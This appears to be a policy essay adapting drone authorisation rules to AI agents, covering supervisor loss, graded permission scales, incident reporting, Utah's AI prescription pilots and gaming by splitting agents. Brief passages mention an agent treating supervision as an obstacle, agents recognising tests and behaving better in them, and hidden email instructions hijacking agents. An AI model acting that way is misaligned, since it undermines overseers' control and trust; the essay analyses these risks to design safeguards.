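Losing contact with its supervisor should never give an agent more freedom. If large refunds went ahead whenever the supervisor failed to answer, a fraudster could benefit from breaking the connection, and so could an agent that treated supervision as an obstacle to its task. The payment system should enforce this rule by refusing any large refund without a recent approval.

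The customer shouldn't have to work out which company caused the problem. The shop should pay the customer what it owes, then seek compensation from the AI company if the model didn't follow the procedure, or from the payment company if its system paid twice.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a drone can mean holding it in place or cutting its motors. A drone with rotors can hover until its battery runs low, but most fixed-wing drones have to keep moving to stay up. If the crew cuts the motors, a drone with rotors falls at once, perhaps onto a motorway it would have cleared in ten seconds, while a fixed-wing drone glides down and may land hundreds of metres away.

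Stopping is a better default for agents than for drones, because software doesn't fall when it stops. An agent that summarises documents can stop at any point and lose only time. But some agents prevent harm by running. If an agent that controls the cooling in a medicine store stops to wait for its supervisor, the medicines may spoil. If an agent stops after buying shares but before placing a stop-loss order, the owner is left exposed to a fall in price until someone acts.

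A company can identify these cases by asking what would happen if the agent did nothing for an hour. If that would cause serious harm, the company needs a fallback, such as an ordinary thermostat or a person on call, before it deploys the agent. The fallback can be much less capable than the agent, since it only has to keep things safe until the supervisor is back.

### Who can withdraw permission

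Aviation regulators have legal control over permission to fly. The FAA can refuse a waiver, and European authorities can refuse an authorisation. Commercial UAV News reports that under Part 108 the FAA could suspend or revoke an operator's privileges if its personnel failed to meet safety standards. Permits would also expire after two years, according to DroneXL, so an operator could not rely indefinitely on one successful application.

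The United States has a much weaker arrangement for AI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

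A company that broke these commitments would not lose permission to run an agent, because it generally doesn't need permission. The shop with the refund agent hasn't signed anything either. However, the accord's deadlines fell only about three months after the signing, while the FAA has been working towards Part 108 since 2021. A voluntary scheme can be a sensible start if legislators later give someone the power to enforce it.

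### Reports and investigations

Part 108 would also make operators report failures that hurt nobody. The first column below comes from the FAA's list, and the second suggests an equivalent for agents:

| Drone operator reports | Company running an agent could report |
|---|---|
| Unplanned or precautionary landing | Emergency stop in the middle of a task |
| Loss of control or communication | Action taken after losing contact with the supervisor |
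| Malfunction that leads to flight in an unauthorised area | Access to a system outside the agent's permission |
| Failure of an automated data service | Failure of a monitor or an outside tool |
| Security breach that causes loss of control | Outsider taking over the agent, for example through instructions hidden in an email |

Operators would also report each drone's total flight hours. With the hours and the number of incidents, the FAA could calculate how often drones lose their links or leave their approved areas. AI companies would need to report how many tasks or payments their agents handled. Otherwise, the company with the most agents might look the most dangerous simply because it had the most incidents.

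Reports show what went wrong but often not why, and a company may not want to find a cause that makes it liable. In American aviation, finding the cause is the job of the NTSB, which describes itself as an independent federal agency that establishes the facts and probable cause of civil aviation accidents (NTSB, 2021). It doesn't write the FAA's rules or approve operators, so it has less reason to protect either. Its investigators traced the two Amazon crashes in Oregon to a software update. That finding is much more useful to other operators than a report of two crashes in bad weather would have been.

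An auditor hired under the accord would do a different job from an accident investigator. Auditors usually examine a company's controls on terms agreed with the company, while an investigator starts from the harm and follows the causes wherever they lead. In the case of the coat, those causes could lie with any of three companies. The shop has the record of the supervisor's approval, the AI company may have the record of what the model did, and the payment company has the record of when the money moved. An investigator would need the legal power to obtain all three, because an audit of one company might not show which system failed first.

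## A graded permission scheme for AI agents, worked through

An accident investigation does little good unless its findings can change what an agent may do next. The agent therefore needs a written permission, with rules for widening and narrowing it. Graduated autonomy is a permission of this kind for one version of an agent doing specified tasks on specified systems. Each of its ordered grades lists what the agent may do while no human follows its steps. The grade changes only when the possible harm or the evidence changes, and neither the agent nor its current user can change the grade.

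A capability level, by contrast, describes what a model can do whether or not anyone permits it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A developer can make a highly capable agent ask before every action, or let an agent with only a calculator run all day unsupervised.

Users can also give an agent more freedom by switching off its requests for approval. Some coding assistants have a setting for this, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) lists as a risk factor. Switching off the requests out of tiredness with clicking "yes" is not graduated autonomy, because the user has learned nothing new about the agent's safety.

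### What moves an agent up or down

Feng and colleagues define five levels of agent autonomy by the user's role. An operator directs the agent's work, a collaborator shares it, and a consultant gives advice when the agent asks. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. An outside body would issue an autonomy certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may work, given its model, tools and environment. To get one, the developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it.

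These levels describe how much a person takes part, which is only loosely related to how much damage the agent could do. An agent that renames holiday photos and one that moves patients between wards could both be at level 4. In the proposed test, the evaluator lets the agent work alone, then adds help until it succeeds often enough. An agent that blunders ahead and fails might therefore get the same level as one that stops to ask, although the first is more dangerous.

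TrustX is closer to a risk assessment. A company scores its agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how many people a mistake could affect and whether anyone could reverse it. A single 3, or autonomy at Feng's level 5, puts the agent in the top tier, where the suggested controls include outside validation and reports to regulators. As with a drone's SAIL, good scores can't make up for a bad one. The framework also calculates an average score, but the average never changes the tier, because it can reach the cut-off of 1.5 only if at least one score is already 2 or higher.

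The framework's own examples show how much a score depends on who assigns it. Liu and colleagues give agents that execute purchases and payments a 1 for authority to act, which their rubric reserves for agents that only read or advise. In the same rubric, "full transaction execution authority" scores a 3, which would move these agents from the middle tier to the top. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective.

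*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a scheme more like a licence. An AI system would get five scores out of 100, for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability, and the lowest would have to pass a threshold set for the country and type of work. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's margin of error would also have to pass. A system that passed would get a certificate with an expiry date, which the authority could suspend or revoke after a serious incident, a change beyond the approved scope or the discovery of false evidence. The paper describes the scheme in detail but reports no scores for any real system.

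The fourth scheme adjusts an agent's permission while it works. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that applies to present conditions. In one test, a trading agent could place orders of up to $10,000, within a ceiling of $30,000 set by its owner. The simulated market then moved into conditions that the agent's evaluation had not covered. The agent had not changed and its test results were still genuine, but they no longer applied. The system cut the limit to $1,000 and let the agent propose orders but not place them. It restored the old limit when normal conditions returned. In another test, the system approved an order, reduced the agent's permission, and then rejected the order when the agent tried to place it.

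Another test applied two risk policies to the same evidence. One policy cut the limit to $1,000 and stopped live trading, while the other allowed live orders of up to $5,000. The permission therefore depends both on the evidence and on how much risk someone decides is acceptable.

Shajari tested only cutting and restoring permissions, using a simulated broker, and never raised an agent above its starting permission. The design has no defence against an agent that recognises tests and behaves better in them. An attacker could also feed the system alarming evidence until the agent was allowed to do almost nothing. Shajari has two pending patent applications on the subject, and so has an interest in the design's success.

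| Scheme | What widens permission | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy certificate (Feng and colleagues) | Evidence that the agent stays within a higher level | A change of model, tools or environment |
| TrustX (Liu and colleagues) | Lower scores, which mean lighter controls | Any score of 3, or autonomy level 5 |
| Authorisation score (Saparning) | All five scores above the threshold | Expiry, incidents, false evidence, stricter thresholds |
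| Continuous authorisation (Shajari) | Evidence that applies again | Conditions the evidence doesn't cover |

None of the four specifies how many tasks an agent must complete safely to earn a given permission. Drone rules can supply that step because they limit how often loss of control may happen according to the harm it would cause.

### A scale for agents

The scale below copies the structure of SORA, with tenfold steps between grades. Every threshold in it is illustrative.

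| Grade | Money lost if control is lost | Harm to patients | Highest rate of losing control | Clean tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to $1,000 | None | 1 in 100 tasks | 300 |
| II | Up to $10,000 | Discomfort or a short delay | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| III | Up to $100,000 | Treatment delayed, no injury | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| IV | Up to $1 million | Temporary injury | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
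| V | Up to $10 million | Lasting injury | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| VI | Up to $100 million | One death | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

Each limit keeps the expected loss to at most $10 per task. At grade II, for example:

1/1,000 × $10,000 = $10

The last column follows from the rule of three. An agent that could do more harm than grade VI allows is too dangerous for the scheme. In the two harm columns, a temporary injury counts as about as serious as losing $1 million. This is a value judgement that a real regulator would have to defend in public.

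The scheme also needs a class for how often the agent's work affects people who have not agreed to take part, as a counterpart to SORA's air risk class. Class a covers work that affects such people in fewer than one task in 10,000, class b fewer than one in 100, class c up to half, and class d more than half. These thresholds are illustrative too. As in SORA, the four classes require at least grades I, II, IV and VI respectively, and the higher of the two grades applies.

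The containment required depends on the worst harm the agent could do if it left its bounds. An illustrative rule requires high containment if that harm is at least four grades above the agent's own grade or could kill someone, medium if it is two or three grades above, and low otherwise. Unlike SORA, this rule never lets a good record reduce the containment required when the agent could kill someone. A declaration is enough proof at grade I, but the company must submit its evidence at grades II and III, and higher grades require outside verification.

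### Three agents

| | Coding in a disposable copy | Buying supplies | Running hospital systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm before mitigation | $200 (grade I) | $450,000 (grade IV) | Several deaths (off the scale) |
| Encounters before mitigation | a | c | d |
| Mitigations | None | Spending cap; agreed suppliers only | No access to the most critical systems; one ward at a time; automatic reversal |
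| Harm after mitigation | Grade I | Grade II | Grade IV |
| Encounters after mitigation | a | b | d |
| Final grade | I | II | VI |
| Containment | High | Medium | High |
| Clean tasks needed | 300 | 3,000 | 30 million |

The first agent fixes bugs in a copy of a company's code that contains no customer data. If the agent goes wrong, the company deletes the copy and loses some computing time. The agent is permitted after 300 clean tasks and a declaration.

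The agent needs much stricter containment than its grade suggests. Suppose the copy runs on the same network as the live customer database, whose loss would cost $5 million. That harm belongs in grade V, four grades above the agent's own, so someone outside the company has to verify the barrier between the copy and the database. The company could avoid this by running the copy on a rented machine with no connection to its own network. If the worst harm the agent could then cause is a $5,000 computing bill, low containment is enough.

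The grade covers only what happens inside the copy. An engineer still has to accept the code before it goes live. To drop that review, the company would need permission for a different task.

The second agent orders supplies for an office group. It places 60 orders a day, worth about $150 each, and about a third go to firms it finds online. Suppose it starts placing wrong orders of $1,500, the finance department notices after ten days, and the company recovers half the money:

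60 orders × $1,500 × 10 days × 0.5 = $450,000

Capping total orders at $10,000 between human checks reduces the loss to $5,000. The payment system enforces the cap, and a person renews it after checking the orders. Normal orders come to $9,000 a day, so someone has to check about once a day. The cap should count everything an order commits the company to pay, so a five-year subscription at $50 a month counts as $3,000.

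The cap alone would leave the agent at grade IV because of the firms it finds online. They invite orders from the public but have not agreed to bear an agent's mistakes, so the agent is in class c. If the company restricts it to suppliers that have agreed to deal with it, most of these encounters disappear. For those that remain, the agent can check whether a colleague has already ordered the same item. The agent is then at grade II, and needs 3,000 clean orders, or 50 days' work with a person approving each one. Medium containment is enough if the worst thing within reach is a bank account holding $3 million. The company needs a way to cut off payments that doesn't depend on the agent's own software.

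The third agent installs updates, restarts servers and manages staff accounts on a hospital's live systems. If it locked everyone out of the patient records for six hours, doctors might miss allergies or give a dose twice, and several patients could die. The hospital can reduce this risk by blocking the agent's access to medication orders and bedside monitors, limiting it to changing one ward's systems at a time, and automatically reversing any change that causes errors. Suppose these safeguards reduce the worst likely result to a temporary injury, which is grade IV.

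The agent still ends up at grade VI, because nurses and doctors use these systems day and night and nearly every change affects someone's work. At 200 changes a day, 30 million clean changes would take about 410 years, so the hospital can't earn this permission through a safe record, however good the agent is.

A narrower permission is feasible. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on language models that help run networks and IT systems. It found comparatively strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change settings. Its ladder of autonomy specifies, for each rung, what the agent may read, what it may change and which checks it cannot bypass. It also separates drafting a change from applying it.

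The hospital could use that separation by letting the agent prepare changes on a standby copy of the ward systems. Staff would test the copy and decide when to switch to it. A mistake on the standby would usually cause only a delay, so grade II might be enough, with 3,000 clean changes (15 days' work). Containment would still have to be high, because the live systems are adjacent to the copy.

### Changing one input

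Suppose the office manager wants to raise the buying agent's cap from $10,000 to $40,000. The possible loss would rise to $20,000, which is grade III. The agent would then need 30,000 clean orders, which would take 500 days. Until then, it can keep its old cap and propose larger orders for a person to approve.

If the manager keeps the old cap but lets the agent place one order in ten with a new firm, the agent returns to class c and therefore grade IV. It would need 300,000 clean orders, which would take nearly 14 years, so in practice the agent would have to find new firms and let a person place the first order.

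The second result seems too strict because the scheme copies the drone table. SORA jumps from SAIL II to SAIL IV between classes b and c because a mid-air collision can kill everyone aboard an aircraft. A mistaken order to a stationery shop usually just wastes money. A regulator of agents would probably want separate minimum grades for encounters that can injure someone and those that can only waste money.

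### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah already has a scheme that widens an AI's permissions in stages. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The pilot lasts a year and covers only treatments applied to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

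If the physician finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is near 3% after 100 cases and near 0.6% after 500. A cream that irritates the skin would belong in grade II on the illustrative scale, which calls for 3,000 clean cases. Utah therefore stops reviewing every case after a sixth as many. This may be reasonable for acne, since a patient can stop using a cream that stings, but it would be hard to defend for a drug that can do lasting damage before anyone notices.

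The size of the weekly sample limits what it can detect. Suppose the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, the sample would have a 64% chance of including at least one error. If the rate rose only to 1%, the chance would be 18%. With a sample this small, the physician can catch a sudden failure within a few weeks but could miss a slow decline for months.

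Other pilot programs in the state use different rules. For Legion Health, the Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to review the first 250 cases beforehand and the next 1,000 afterwards, followed by monthly samples. Agreement must exceed 98% in the first stage and 99% in the second. Four disagreements in the first 250 cases would therefore be acceptable, although the true rate could then be as high as 3.6%. But because the pass marks are stated, everyone knows in advance what would stop the company from moving to the next stage.

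Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can renew that class on its own, and that about 10% are then sampled at random. A good record with blood pressure pills therefore doesn't allow the AI to renew antidepressants on its own, just as a drone's approval covers only one kind of operation.

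In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), describes how the system automatically refers cases to a physician. Hooper Lundy also notes that reported incidents ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

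The consumer group Public Citizen objects to staged review itself. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warns that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". This is true, and graduated autonomy is meant to work this way. The objection is persuasive if the remaining checks are too few to catch a decline in the AI's performance, or if nobody has to restore full review when one is found. A scheme that can only loosen review will eventually end it, so for each stage Utah should state what result would return the AI to the previous one.

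Utah's arrangement does include two good safeguards. Doctronic's agreement lasts 12 months, so its permission lapses unless someone renews it. The state's AI office must also work with the agency that regulates the industry to grant such an agreement, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

### Narrowing a permission by place

California narrowed Waymo's permission by place on 11 November 2026, when it barred the company's driverless cars from freeways (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, 2026). Several cars had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no collisions or injuries, then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

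If the company replied that its cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, that average would be weak evidence of how the cars handle a closed freeway, unless the miles included many closures. The regulator would also be right to act before a car injured anyone, since SORA counts a loss of control even when it does no damage. Because several cars made the same mistake, the regulator would have reason to suspect a fault in the whole fleet.

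A company could narrow its buying agent's permission in the same way. If the agent kept misreading one supplier's price list, the company could suspend orders to that supplier and let the others continue. This works only if the fault is specific to that supplier. If the agent misreads prices written with a decimal comma, it will make the same mistake with every supplier that writes them that way, and the company should suspend orders to all of them.

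### Do aviation's rules fit AI systems at all?

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) argues that aviation's requirements carry over to the documents that govern AI systems, but not to the systems themselves. In the most critical aircraft software, engineers must be able to trace every piece of code to a requirement and every requirement to a test. Nobody can do this for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training rather than a written design. Zietsman quotes EASA's view that the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic". An agent's instructions, by contrast, are a fixed text, so a reviewer can check whether they define success, set limits and specify when they expire.

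The objection is right about tracing code, but most of the scheme above doesn't depend on tracing. A SORA assessment covers how often an operator loses control, who is underneath the drone, and what stops it from leaving its area. A company can assess the equivalent risks and safeguards for an agent whose behaviour is only statistically predictable. For example, a spending cap in the payment system works whatever the model outputs.

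The objection does matter at the highest grades, where drone authorities rely on design evidence instead of flight hours. Such evidence is mostly unavailable for an AI model, and almost no one can accumulate 30 million clean tasks. So for now, grades V and VI mainly identify work that a person should still follow. Even grade IV is realistic only for agents that do the same kind of task in huge numbers.

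Zietsman's proposal for documents is still useful. None of the 34 AI governance documents he scored, such as instruction files, stated when it would stop being valid. He acknowledges that scoring them with a framework he designed is circular, but the absence of expiry conditions is less open to interpretation than a score for quality. He contrasts this absence with aviation's rules for software tools, under which a change of circumstances cancels a tool's approval unless the applicant shows that the change makes no difference.

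To follow that rule, the buying agent's permit could name the model, the instructions, the suppliers and the cap, and lapse when any of them changes. It could also lapse after 90 days even if nothing changes. But as Zietsman accepts, a complete permit doesn't ensure that the agent obeys it. The payment system still has to enforce the cap, and someone has to notice when the model changes.

### Splitting and relabelling

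Grades give operators a reason to make risky work look safe. A company that wants to buy a $50,000 machine without review could have its agent order the parts in ten purchases of $5,000. It could also run ten buying agents, each with its own $10,000 cap. Each agent could lose $5,000 and would qualify for grade II, but together they could lose $50,000, which is grade III.

TrustX gives a group of agents the highest tier of any member. This stops a company from hiding one dangerous agent among several harmless ones, but it doesn't raise the grade of the ten buyers, because none of them is above grade II. The scheme has to grade the total possible loss from all agents that work for the same operator on the same kind of task. As with the refund agents, the buyers should share one cap that covers all linked orders over a period.

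Some splits are legitimate. The hospital separates preparing a change from applying it, which makes patients safer because a person stands between the two steps. If a second agent applied whatever the first one prepared, the pair would be equivalent to the original grade VI agent. A useful test of a split is to ask what the parts could do together if they all went wrong at once.

Relabelling can be harder to spot. An operator could describe a change to live systems as "routine maintenance", or add an approval button to avoid the strictest controls. TrustX automatically puts an agent at autonomy level 5 in the top tier, but may put one at level 4 in the middle tier. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent is about as risky as a level 5 agent if the user approves everything with a click. Regulators should therefore grade actions by their effects, such as money leaving an account,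 and give credit for human approval only if the approvers catch dangerous actions planted among the ordinary ones.

Saparning expects operators to game any certificate that gives access to a market. He proposes requiring a pass on every score, tying each score to evidence that nobody can alter unnoticed, and letting regulators tighten thresholds when they find a trick. These defences make it harder to inflate a score, but they don't prevent splitting, because each piece can pass on its own without an inflated score.

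His suggestion that insurers should enforce the scheme may help more. An insurer liable for the losses of all ten buying agents has good reason to count them as one risk, whatever the company calls them. It has less reason to look for harms its policy excludes, so a regulator would still have to check for those.
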